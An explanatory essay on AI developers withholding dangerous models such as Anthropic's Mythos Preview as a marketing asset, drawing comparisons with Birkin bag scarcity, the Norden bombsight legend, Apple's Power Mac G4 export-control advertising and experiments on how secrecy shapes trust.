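# Restricted access to dangerous AI systems as a marketing asset

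## How withholding a product can raise its value

Restricted release means giving selected users access to an AI system while withholding it from the public. Developers usually defend it on safety grounds, arguing that the system can do something dangerous and that people cannot misuse it without access. OpenAI cited safety in 2019 when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Anthropic did the same on 7 April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into software, and offered it only to organisations that would use it for defence. The practice may be spreading. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future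 models for internal use only.

Refusing to sell an AI system because it is dangerous can also advertise it, since the danger and the usefulness often come from the same ability. A model that can find the holes in a bank's software could help the bank fix them or help criminals exploit them, so a developer that warns of the danger also vouches for the usefulness. A car maker gains nothing comparable by advertising faulty brakes, because the fault only makes the car worse. The refusal to sell also suggests that the developer is willing to give up money for safety. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, written for the public relations trade, compares the effect with high fashion, where scarcity creates desire, and adds that in AI it also brings suspicion and the attention of regulators.

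### Models, tokens and thresholds

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Customers rarely hold a copy of one. The model usually runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and the customer's software sends it requests through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program calls on another. The developer can therefore restrict access by choosing which customers to admit, monitoring what they do and cutting them off. It loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download.

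Anthropic restricted who could buy Mythos Preview but still sold it. Developers charge for API use by the token, a chunk of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on its programme for the chosen organisations, lists the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 10,000 tokens of code to read and a 2,000-token reply costs 50 cents.

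Anthropic was worried about Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, Mythos Preview could do this in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. Defenders could use the same ability to repair flaws before attackers find them, but attackers could use it to break in first.

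A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its own thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published policy on limiting catastrophic risk. One threshold, for models that automate AI research, is crossed when a model compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. According to a footnote, the RSP did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic chose to do so, largely because of the model's cyber skills. A developer has more room to suit its own interests when it makes such a choice afresh than when it applies a rule it wrote beforehand.

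### Kinds of release and kinds of shortage

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a widely used account by the researcher Solaiman, in which release ranges from fully closed systems, through hosted access and downloadable weights, to fully open ones. General release here means offering a system to any paying customer or to the public. Staged release means publishing it in steps, with smaller or weaker versions first. The steps can also be degrees of openness. For example, a developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed starting with research papers, then opening an API, and publishing the weights last.

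By June 2026, Anthropic was selling most of what a Mythos-class model could do while restricting a few of its abilities. On 9 June it put a model called Fable 5 on general release, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. When a Fable user asks about a blocked subject, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5 the same day, with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

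Scarcity is induced when the seller chooses it, but a developer may also have to limit access because it lacks computing capacity. According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told investors that limited capacity explained Anthropic's delay of Mythos. Anthropic's capacity was tight. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a filmed interview, Amodei said that the company had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter, a pace of roughly eightyfold a year.

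In principle, an observer can tell a capacity shortage from a safety restriction by how it ends and whom it excludes. A capacity shortage ends when new machines arrive, and until then the seller can ration access by price or by queue. A safety restriction should end when safeguards or defences improve, and it should sort customers by what they are likely to do with the system. In practice, both may hold at once. If every chip is already running other models that earn money, a developer forgoes little revenue by holding back a new one for safety reasons.

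### What a developer can gain

Withholding a system most directly benefits its maker by raising people's estimate of what it can do. Few buyers can test a frontier model thoroughly even when it is on sale, and nobody outside the chosen group can test one that is withheld. PRmoment observes that people then rely on proxies, such as who has access and who seems worried. JPMorgan Chase, for example, was one of the first organisations admitted, and EconDash's *Jamie Dimon says broad access to Mythos would be like giving* quotes its chief executive comparing broad access with handing "ballistic missiles to individuals". A company could hardly buy such publicity. 404 Media noted that many critics of the industry regard its warnings as self-serving because they make the companies seem more valuable and more powerful. But an accurate warning about a dangerous model will also impress people.

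Exclusivity benefits the customers whom the developer admits, and the developer can hope to share in that benefit through its prices or their loyalty. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its launch partners and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. These organisations got a head start in repairing their own software. They also gained status, since a place on the list marked a firm as one whose systems the world depends on. Both benefits shrink as the list grows, whereas ordinary software is no less valuable to its existing users when someone else buys it, and is often more valuable.

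A company's reputation for responsibility can outlast the product it withholds. This reputation matters most to customers who sign long contracts and fear embarrassment. Amodei said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that business customers care a great deal about trust and long-term relationships, and that Anthropic chose to serve them partly for that reason. The reputation also helps with hiring. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that Anthropic can offer researchers both the chance to build something enormously powerful and a reputation for taking its dangers seriously. But the company's reputation is easily damaged. Reports that outsiders had accessed Mythos without permission might have been treated as an operational lapse, but they became a test of whether the company could be trusted because it had built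 its story on control.

Restricting a model can also give its developer bargaining power. A bank that fears the model wants to use it, a government that fears it wants to examine it, and both have to ask the developer. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that within days of the Mythos announcement, German banks were consulting the authorities and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. Within a month, Amodei and Dimon were sharing a stage in Lower Manhattan, where the interviewer first asked whether the alarm over AI-enabled cyberattacks was warranted (Fortune, 2026). But the developer may alarm a government so much that it imposes its own restrictions. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both for everyone.

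### What a developer gives up

The obvious cost of withholding a product is lost sales. Amodei said that releasing Mythos would have helped Anthropic commercially. The company also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the organisations it gave access to, so some of the permitted use brought in no new money.

Restricting access also deprives a developer of usage data, a loss that is harder to see from outside. Developers improve their models by studying how people use them, and Stratechery calls real-world use the most powerful lever a frontier developer has. The essay cites subscriptions as evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a $200 plan bought $8,000 worth of use of Anthropic's Claude, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Stratechery interprets the discount as partly a payment for data and partly a way to compete for customers. A developer will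 learn much less from a model that a few dozen organisations use for one purpose than from a model with millions of users.

The remaining drawback is a lost lead, since rivals keep working while a model is withheld. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a model has only that long before a free substitute appears, withholding it for two months uses up a good part of the time when it would sell best. But withholding can also protect the lead by preventing distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Competitors often catch up this way, but they need to be able to query the better model. A withheld model can also attract publicity while nobody can buy it.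 Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Motive, effect and justification

Disputes about restriction tend to conflate the developer's motive, what the developer gained and whether the restriction was justified, though each question calls for different evidence. Sceptics usually infer motive from effect. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that some of those behind the GPT-2 announcement went on to Anthropic, and accuses them of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" strategy for seven years. Stratechery accepts that Anthropic's safety policies are good for its business but still concludes that the company believes what it says. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, also likens the launch to OpenAI's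 handling of GPT-2, but allows that the caution may be justified.

A small piece of algebra shows why profit cannot settle the question of motive. Commey writes a developer's payoff from a release policy *r* as

$$U_L(r) = \pi_r - \chi J_r$$

where π is the profit under that policy, *J* is the harm the policy leads to over time (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of the harm that the developer treats as its own loss. Suppose that restriction raises profit and reduces harm. A developer with χ equal to zero, which cares nothing for the harm, will restrict the system for the money. A developer with a high χ will restrict it as well, and would have done so at some loss. The two act alike, and both make money. Bad faith would have to show itself elsewhere, for instance in a developer that dropped its caution as soon as caution stopped paying.

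Justification depends on facts about the world that neither profit nor sincerity can supply. If the point of a restriction is to let defenders go first, Commey gives the condition it must meet:

$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$$

To gain an exclusive head start, the selected defenders must have their protection in place before capable attackers get a comparable system and before the public release. A partner that needs ten weeks to ship a repair gains no such head start from an eight-week window. In the illustrative baseline of Commey's model, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, while ordinary defenders without access take about 1.43. A developer that sincerely restricts a system to keep it from attackers could therefore leave most defenders worse placed than those attackers. Whether restriction does more good than harm also depends on other factors,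 such as how many casual criminals a general release would equip.

A restriction may be sincere, justified and profitable at once. Profiting from one doesn't show that a developer acted in bad faith, though it does make the restriction weaker evidence of good character. One question about the cases that follow is whether restriction raised the value of the system or the standing of its maker. The answer depends on what the same system would have earned on general release, which nobody observes, and a strong model would have sold well anyway. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but that quarter ended a week before the company announced Mythos Preview, so the announcement cannot explain the growth.

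Whether the restriction can still show an observer that the developer was careful depends on what a careless developer would have done in the same position, and so on how the gains compare with the costs. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Cost is the right thing to look for, since economists call an act a costly signal when a sender without the claimed quality would not find it worthwhile. Outsiders have to estimate the cost because the developer keeps most of the relevant figures private.

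## The Hermès Birkin bag and the economics of luxury scarcity

Luxury firms turned away willing buyers long before AI developers did, and economists have several explanations for why this can be profitable. The Birkin, a leather handbag that the French company Hermès named after the actor Jane Birkin, is a useful case because its resale prices are public, so an observer can compare what the shop charges with what people will pay. No such comparison is possible for an AI model that its developer withholds.

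### How Hermès rations the bag

Hermès makes a limited number of Birkins, and its shops choose whom to offer one. The company doesn't disclose its output or its selling policies. For *End of an era?*, Hummel, Reid and Parodi (2026) spoke to six resellers who get bags from Hermès customers. The resellers said that access generally depends on how much a customer has already spent on the brand's scarves, clothes and shoes, though the policy differs between regions and shops. Two of them estimated that customers typically spend $10,000 to $20,000 before a shop offers them a Birkin or a Kelly, the brand's other famous bag.

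The customer then pays much less for the bag than it would sell for elsewhere. In Britain, Hermès sells a black Birkin 25, one of the most popular versions, for £9,390. Two resellers ask about £20,000 and £24,000 for an unworn one. Auction prices are lower. According to the brokerage Bernstein, the Birkin 25 resold for about 1.7 times its retail price in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 2.6 times at the peak in 2022.

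It is hard to say how much of the shortage is deliberate. Hermès's chief executive, Axel Dumas, told reporters that output depends largely on the supply of fully trained artisans and good leather, and the company has opened about one workshop a year. But limited supply alone does not explain the queue, because Hermès could eliminate it by raising the price, which it keeps well below what people would pay.

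One explanation is that customers make up the difference by buying other Hermès goods first. On a $10,000 bag, a resale price of 2.6 times retail gives the buyer a gain of $16,000 before fees, which would cover most or all of the earlier spending that resellers describe. At 1.7 times retail, the gain is $7,000, less than even the lower estimate of that spending. Analysts and consultants told Hummel and colleagues that demand for Hermès clothing, scarves and perfume is now cooling, which they take as a sign that fewer customers are trying to qualify for a Birkin. The bank UBS, which downgraded Hermès shares to "sell" in October 2026, estimates that sellers worldwide now list six to seven times as many Birkins and Kellys as before the pandemic. Some of the decline may come from weaker demand for luxury generally, and one large reseller said that its Birkin prices had not fallen.

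Two American shoppers, Tina Cavalleri and Mark Glinoga, argued in a *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the arrangement is illegal tying, which means making the sale of one product conditional on the purchase of another. They said the extra purchases raise the true price of a Birkin. Judge James Donato dismissed the case in September 2025 and barred the shoppers from filing it again, according to The Fashion Law's *Hermès Urges 9th Circuit to Reject Appeal Over Birkin Antitrust Claims* (2026). He held that they had not plausibly defined a market for the tied goods or adequately alleged that Hermès restrained competition in it. He also said that favouring customers who spend heavily does not by itself break antitrust law.

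The shoppers appealed, and Hermès replied in May 2026 that it has no purchase requirement. The shoppers answered that at this stage they need only allege tying plausibly, not prove it (MLex, *Hermès customers defend sufficiency of Birkin's US tying claims on appeal*, 2026). The appeal was still open in July 2026. Donato ruled on the complaint without a trial, so the court never established how Hermès allocates its bags.

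### Display and exclusivity

Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people buy expensive things partly to show that they can afford them. In 1950 the economist Harvey Leibenstein added this idea to the theory of demand and distinguished two motives. In the Veblen effect, demand rises with price because a high price displays the buyer's wealth or rank. In the snob effect, demand falls as more people own the good. A buyer with the first motive might happily carry a bag that thousands of others own, provided everyone knows it was expensive, while a buyer with the second might prefer a cheap bag that nobody else can find.

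Leibenstein added that display depends on the price other people think the buyer paid. A customer who gets a Birkin for £9,390 may therefore be showing it off to people who think it cost £20,000. In both the Veblen effect and the snob effect, buyers know what the product is and how much they want it. The Veblen effect depends on onlookers who can't see the buyer's bank balance and so judge the buyer's wealth by the bag. The snob effect requires buyers to know roughly how many other people own one.

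*Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Bagwell and Bernheim, 1996) examines when a seller can charge extra for display alone. In its model, "budget" brands sell at marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. "Luxury" brands are no better, but people who want to advertise their wealth pay more for them. This premium can survive when preferences lack the single-crossing property, which here means roughly that buying a little more is always less of a sacrifice for the rich than for the poor. When the property holds, the premium usually cannot survive, because the rich can stand out by buying more or better goods at ordinary prices and have no reason to overpay for a label.

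The snob effect gives a seller a reason to make fewer units. Suppose that a firm has *N* identical potential customers and sells *n* bags, each of which costs *c* to make. A customer values the bag at *v* for its ordinary uses, plus an amount *e* for every potential customer who goes without one. If the firm charges each buyer's full valuation, its profit is

$$\Pi(n) = n\,[\,v - c + e(N - n)\,]$$

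Let *N* be 100, *v* $2,000, *c* $1,000 and *e* $80. If the firm sells to everyone, nobody gets any exclusivity, so the price is $2,000 and the profit $100,000. If it sells only 50 bags, each buyer pays $6,000 and the profit rises to $250,000.

Now raise the ordinary value *v* to $12,000 and leave the other numbers alone. Selling 100 bags at $12,000 earns $1.1 million, while selling 50 at $16,000 earns only $750,000. Buyers care about exclusivity as much as before, but the firm now gives up too much on each lost sale. Turning one customer away costs the firm a margin of *v* − *c* and lets it charge each of the others *e* more, so restriction pays only when

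$$e(N - 1) > v - c$$

Prices for the rarest Birkins fit the snob effect. Christie's *How we know your Hermès handbag is the real deal* (2026) reports that one rare version sold for HK$4,318,000 in May 2026, when the premium on ordinary Birkins was well below its peak. But an auction house has an interest in publicising such sales, and the rarest bags also differ from ordinary ones in materials and design.

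### Queues, frenzies and hidden quality

The firm in that example charges everything its buyers will pay, so it has a small output but no queue. Gary Becker tried to explain the queue in a 1991 article on restaurant pricing. He described a seafood restaurant in California that had long queues but did not raise its prices, while a similar one across the street had empty tables. He proposed that each person's demand depends on how many others want the same thing, which Leibenstein had called the bandwagon effect. If the popular restaurant raises its prices, a few customers leave, which makes it less attractive to the rest. The whole queue may then vanish, so the owner does better to leave prices alone.

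Becker's customers know the price and can see how popular the restaurant is. They may enjoy what other people enjoy, or they may take the crowd as a sign that the food is good. *Bandwagons and Market Demand* (Gisser, McClure and colleagues, 2009) points out that Leibenstein put a limit on this process, because people have limited incomes and at some point stop responding to further increases in other people's demand. A Birkin can benefit from both bandwagon and snob effects, even though they seem to pull in opposite directions, if buyers like to own something that many people want and few have.

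*Buying Frenzies and Seller-Induced Excess Demand* (DeGraba, 1995) assumes that customers do not yet know how much they will value a new product. They would rather wait to find out, but the seller wants them to buy now because their valuations are more alike before they learn. Suppose that each of 100 customers has an even chance of valuing a product at $100 or $20, for an average of $60, and that the product costs nothing to make. Once customers know their valuations, the seller earns the most by charging $100 and selling to the 50 or so who value it that highly, for about $5,000.

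If the seller instead makes only 99 units and offers them immediately at $60, it can earn $5,940. Customers who expect the others to rush will rush too, because anyone who waits will find nothing left. With 100 units, a customer could safely wait and buy only if the product turned out to be worth $100.

The frenzy depends on customers believing that they cannot buy later. Pascal Courty and Javad Nasiry, in research summarised by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017), point out that most manufacturers keep selling after the launch. In their two-period model, ordinary sales follow an initial frenzy, and the firm can still gain substantially from the frenzy. Liu and Schiraldi (2014), in *Buying frenzies in durable-goods markets*, give resale a larger role. In their model, some early buyers discover that they do not want the product much and sell it to people who want it more. This second-hand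 trade creates extra value and gives the seller a reason to cause a shortage at launch.

Axel Stock and Subramanian Balachander (2005) treat scarcity as a sign of quality. In their model, the seller knows how good the product is. Some buyers do not, but they can see that the product is scarce. Scarcity will persuade these buyers only if the seller of a poor product would lose by making it scarce too. This could be true if, for instance, well-informed customers buy first and would not buy a poor product.

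*Excess demand as a signal of product quality*, a doctoral dissertation, tests a similar theory on 15 years of inventories and sales of new luxury and sports cars. The results fit the theory, though good cars may also run short simply because many people want them.

### What the experiments found

In most experiments on scarcity, researchers show a product to some people with a message such as "limited edition" and to others without it. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combined 416 effects from 131 studies. Across the 193 effects on purchase intentions, scarcity raised intentions by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. If intentions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the scarcity message would have about a 59% chance of being keener to buy than a randomly chosen person who did not.

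Barton and colleagues separated products that run short because many people buy them, products whose seller limits the supply, and offers with a deadline. Over all products, the differences between these kinds of scarcity were too small to be statistically significant. But they mattered a good deal for particular kinds of product, as these average effects on purchase intentions show:

| Kind of product | High demand | Limited supply | Deadline |
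|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bought for pleasure | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Bought for practical use | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Used where others can see it | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Used out of sight | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Highly important to the buyer | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Limited supply works best for products like the Birkin, which people buy largely for pleasure and carry in public. It had no detectable effect for practical products, although that estimate averages only ten effects and its margin of error runs from −0.27 to 0.22. High demand worked much better for these products, perhaps because other people's purchases are evidence that the product does its job.

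Scarcity also raised people's estimates of a product's quality by 0.47 standard deviations, more than it raised their intention to buy. These results are weaker evidence about actual spending, since 178 of the 193 effects on purchase intentions came from hypothetical purchases and 152 from students. Another meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, found that high demand increases the likelihood of purchase more than restricted supply does. It also found a stronger effect for products that send a social signal.

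### How far the comparison extends to AI

Companies mostly buy AI to get work done, which makes *v* large in the numerical example. A bank that uses a model to find holes in its own software would value it almost as much if every other bank had it too. A developer with customers like this would usually earn more by selling widely. The experiments on practical products suggest the same, though they tested consumers, not companies. But a company can want exclusivity for reasons other than display. A trading firm might pay far more for a model that its competitors could not use, and a developer could profit from selling to only a few such firms.

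Access to an AI model is also hard to see, since a bank's customers cannot tell which model checked its code. The developer can make access visible by announcing who has it, as Anthropic did with its Glasswing launch partners. This shows an organisation's importance more than its wealth, because the developer chose the organisations instead of auctioning the places. Customers and regulators may also take access as evidence that a company looks after its security, a practical benefit that a handbag does not offer.

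An AI developer has much less time than Hermès to profit from scarcity. Copies of the Birkin do little damage to its price because buyers are paying for the name, but a rival model that does the same work takes customers away, and one may appear within months. Customers may not even have to wait for a rival, since Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release about two months after it announced Mythos Preview. Customers who expect this have little reason to join the kind of buying frenzy DeGraba describes. Those who need the model for defence may still be in a hurry, but that is because attackers might reach them first.

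AI access has no legitimate resale market comparable to the one for handbags. A developer can cut off a customer who passes access on, so there is no public resale price to show demand, and customers cannot recover their spending by selling their access. The incentive that Liu and Schiraldi describe is also missing. The lack of resale helps the developer in one respect, because access to a model ends when the developer withdraws it and leaves no second-hand supply. A Birkin lasts for decades and can return to the market at any time, and UBS is worried about the growing supply of second-hand bags.

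The idea that scarcity signals quality carries over better to restricted models, because buyers have to judge them indirectly. But a sold-out product shows buyers that other people paid for it, while a withheld model shows only that its developer decided not to sell it. The developer of a mediocre model could also withhold it and call it dangerous, and would lose few sales. A mediocre model would have trouble passing the independent benchmarks, outside tests and customer trials that PRmoment advises companies to have ready when their publicity runs ahead of access.

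## The Norden bombsight and the Power Mac G4: secrecy and export controls as advertising

The US armed forces kept the Norden bombsight, an aiming instrument for bombers, secret before and during the Second World War. Americans could not examine it or look up its resale price, as shoppers can with a Birkin, but many believed it could put a bomb into a pickle barrel from several miles up. In 1999, Apple used a milder restriction to advertise the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer it described as so powerful that US export rules kept it out of some countries. Psychologists have tested parts of what may have happened in these cases by asking people to rate documents labelled secret or films labelled unsuitable.

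### The bombsight and the pickle barrel

Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer who had moved to the United States, began working for the US Navy in 1918. A bombardier using his bombsight found the target through a telescope and entered the wind, speed and altitude. A mechanical computer calculated where to release the bomb, and the autopilot, linked to the bombsight, flew the aircraft there.

Precision bombing from high altitude left little room for error. *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll, 2008) gives an example from the historian Stephen McFarland, in which a bomber at 23,000 feet releases its bomb 8,875 feet short of the target and the bomb falls for 38 seconds. An error of two miles an hour in speed and 25 feet in altitude would move the point of impact by 115 feet, but a standard 500-pound bomb was lethal only within 60 to 90 feet.

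The armed forces closely guarded the bombsight's mechanism. Some commanders had their trainees swear an oath of secrecy, and the version in Norwalk Historical Society's *A Legendary Military Secret* includes a promise to protect the secret "if need be, with my life itself". But claims about what the sight could do circulated freely. Theodore Barth, the president of Norden's company, said in 1940 that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet.

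Nobody knows who first claimed that the Norden bombsight could hit a pickle barrel. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem* mentions a journalist who wrote in 1939 that it could do so from 18,000 feet. According to Air University's *The Enigma of the Norden Bombsight*, Army information officers put the height at 30,000. The company used the barrel in its own publicity and had a Latin motto, which Drapeau loosely translates as a promise that Norden would hit better pickle barrels when someone built them.

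The best results came from the manufacturer. Bergquist (2010), in *Once top-secret WWII bombsights see light of day*, reports that its tests under ideal conditions put bombs within a 100-foot circle from 20,000 feet. Correll's figures for the armed forces are much worse:

| Occasion | Altitude (feet) | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Barth's claim, 1940 | 30,000 | Hits a 15-foot square |
| Manufacturer's tests | 20,000 | Within a 100-foot circle |
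| Air Corps practice, 1940 | 15,000 | Average error of 400 feet |
| Eighth Air Force, 1943 | – | Average error of 1,200 feet; 16% of bombs within 1,000 feet |
| Eighth Air Force, whole war | 21,000 (average) | 31.8% of bombs within 1,000 feet |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 30,700 | 800 feet from the aiming point |

In 1940 the average practice bomb, dropped from half the altitude in Barth's claim, missed by more than 375 feet. That is over fifty times the distance from the centre of a 15-foot square to its edge. Drapeau points out that from 20,000 feet, the sight's crosshairs would have hidden a pickle barrel completely.

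The wartime figures reflect combat conditions and tactics as well as the quality of the bombsight. Crews had to aim through cloud and smoke while under fire, and in many formations every aircraft dropped its bombs when the leader did, which spread them over a wide area. Although the publicity exaggerated its advantage, the sight was very good for its time. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight* credits it with unprecedented accuracy when connected to an autopilot, which was made by Norden's rival Sperry.

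### What the secrecy prevented

An outsider who doubted the pickle barrel story had no way to test it. The Museum of Aviation's *The Politics, Pickle Barrels and Propaganda of the Norden Bombsight* explains that the military would not discuss the sight and everyone who worked with it was sworn to secrecy, so nobody could dispel myths such as the popular one that the crosshairs were strands of blonde human hair. Newspapers and film studios could build stories on such details. The museum suggests that Norden probably accepted the secrecy because it also kept his only product away from Sperry.

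The secrecy failed to keep the sight from the enemy. A Norden employee sold drawings of it to Germany in 1938, and the Germans later recovered many of the sights from crashed bombers. German engineers could therefore study the instrument while it was still secret from the American public.

American war planners were not fooled either, because they had the practice scores. In 1941 they used these to calculate that a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2% chance of hitting a target 100 feet square, and that they would need about 220 bombers for a 90% chance of destroying it. The legend flourished among people who, unlike the planners, did not depend on accurate figures. It was still useful to the Air Corps because, as Correll notes, it reinforced the case for daylight precision bombing, on which the service had based its strategy.

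It is hard to say how much of the legend came from the secrecy. Barth was an energetic promoter and would have boasted about an unclassified bombsight too, but rivals and reporters could then have tested one or published the practice scores next to his claims. The popular press and nostalgic former bombardiers kept the pickle barrel story going for years after the war, even though it had gone out of fashion among professionals.

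### Apple's "Personal Supercomputer"

Apple released the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. US export rules at the time sorted countries into tiers and limited the computing power that companies could ship to some of them without a licence. According to TechJunkie, the third tier included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. Every computer shipped to the fourth tier, which included Cuba, Iran and North Korea, needed a licence. The rules went back to a 1979 law, which was meant to keep powerful computers out of communist hands, as Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* explains.

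Most accounts give the limit as one gigaflop, or a billion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers that can have decimal places) per second. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* quotes a range of 0.8 to 3.2 gigaflops for the slowest G4, so every model fell under the rule. These figures are approximate because the regulations used a different unit, millions of theoretical operations per second.

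Apple called the Power Mac G4 a "Personal Supercomputer". Its television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer while a narrator said the US government had classified it as a weapon. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* quotes the last line: "As for Pentium PCs, well, they're harmless." Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, told an audience at Apple Expo that the G4 was "classified as a supercomputer by the U.S. government". His description was more accurate than the advertisement's, because the 1979 export-control law covered civilian goods with possible military uses, and a separate law covered arms.

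The Clinton administration had already decided to raise the limit when Apple advertised the restriction. It made the decision in July 1999, before the G4's launch, and the change took effect in January 2000. Tom's Hardware gives the new limit as 6.5 gigaflops, which looks like a conversion of 6,500 million theoretical operations per second. The G4 then no longer counted as a supercomputer, and Apple could sell it freely in most of the countries that had been closed to it.

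Apple's label came from a government that had no interest in selling Macs, which made the boast more believable than Barth's. But the government had judged only that the G4 exceeded a certain speed, and had not compared it with a Pentium PC on the work customers wanted to do. As technology improves, a growing number of ordinary products also exceed any fixed limit, so doing so becomes less impressive every year. Pessimists Archive notes that an iPhone 15 Pro reaches about 2,000 gigaflops.

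Customers in the United States could buy a G4 and compare it with other machines, so any false impression could not last as long as the one about the bombsight. It is also unclear how many sales came from the campaign, because the G4 was new and fast. The story did last, and Business Insider retold it after the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's models in 2026. Ground News' *Apple once faced a US export control on its 'supercomputer'* summarizes that retelling.

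### Do people trust secrets more?

The secrecy heuristic is the tendency to think information is better because it is labelled secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested it in three experiments on American foreign policy.

In the first experiment, 97 people recruited online played State Department advisers and judged four foreign politicians after reading one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. Some learned that the unfavourable facts had been classified and the favourable ones were public, and others learned the reverse. *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a New Yorker article, reports that support for the politicians, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were. Participants gave more weight to the facts labelled secret.

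In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real government papers about Belarus's sale of military aircraft to Peru, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, which advises the president. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports average quality ratings of 7.46 out of 11 for papers described that way and 6.93 for the others. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level.

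The secrecy label apparently raised the score of the NSC paper a lot but not that of the State Department paper, a difference the average doesn't show. The NSC paper scored 8 when students thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. If the two groups of students were about equal in size, the State Department paper must have scored roughly 6.9 as a secret document and 7.0 as a public one.

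Everyone in the third experiment read the same 1978 NSC memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' report that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the NSC had acted more wisely on it. Richey cites a correlation of 0.41 (p = 0.003) between ratings of the information and ratings of the decisions. Together, these figures imply a sample of only about 50.

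Trusting secrets more may not be a mistake. The intelligence writer Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's article, asked for evidence that classified reports are less likely to be accurate than newspaper reports. Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read the result. In terms of probability, the label should change a reader's mind according to how often good and poor documents receive it:

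$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{secret})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{secret})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})}\times\frac{P(\text{secret}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{secret}\mid\text{poor})}$$

If an agency classifies 60% of its good reports and 20% of its poor ones, the label triples the odds that a report is good. If it classifies everything, the label does not change the odds. The participants in the experiments did not know that the researchers had assigned the labels at random, so they may have been applying a sensible rule. The rule becomes unreliable when whoever attaches the label gains from being believed, as Barth did and as a company does when it withholds its own product.

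### Trusting a secret and approving of it

People can think highly of secret information and still dislike having it kept from them. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020) reports three survey experiments, each with 1,000 American adults, about imaginary US interventions abroad. In a typical scenario, the government helped rebels against a dictator and either told the public or kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had worked and rated it again.

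Before people knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in the first two experiments and by about 0.9 points in the third, where military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. Once people knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by only about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 points, while success raised it by about 1.2. Americans seem to object mildly to secrecy and to forgive it when the outcome is good.

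These findings are compatible with those of Travers and colleagues, whose participants rated documents they could read and decisions based on those documents. Myrick asked about a government that hid its own actions. People might believe that a withheld AI model is powerful and still resent the company for withholding it.

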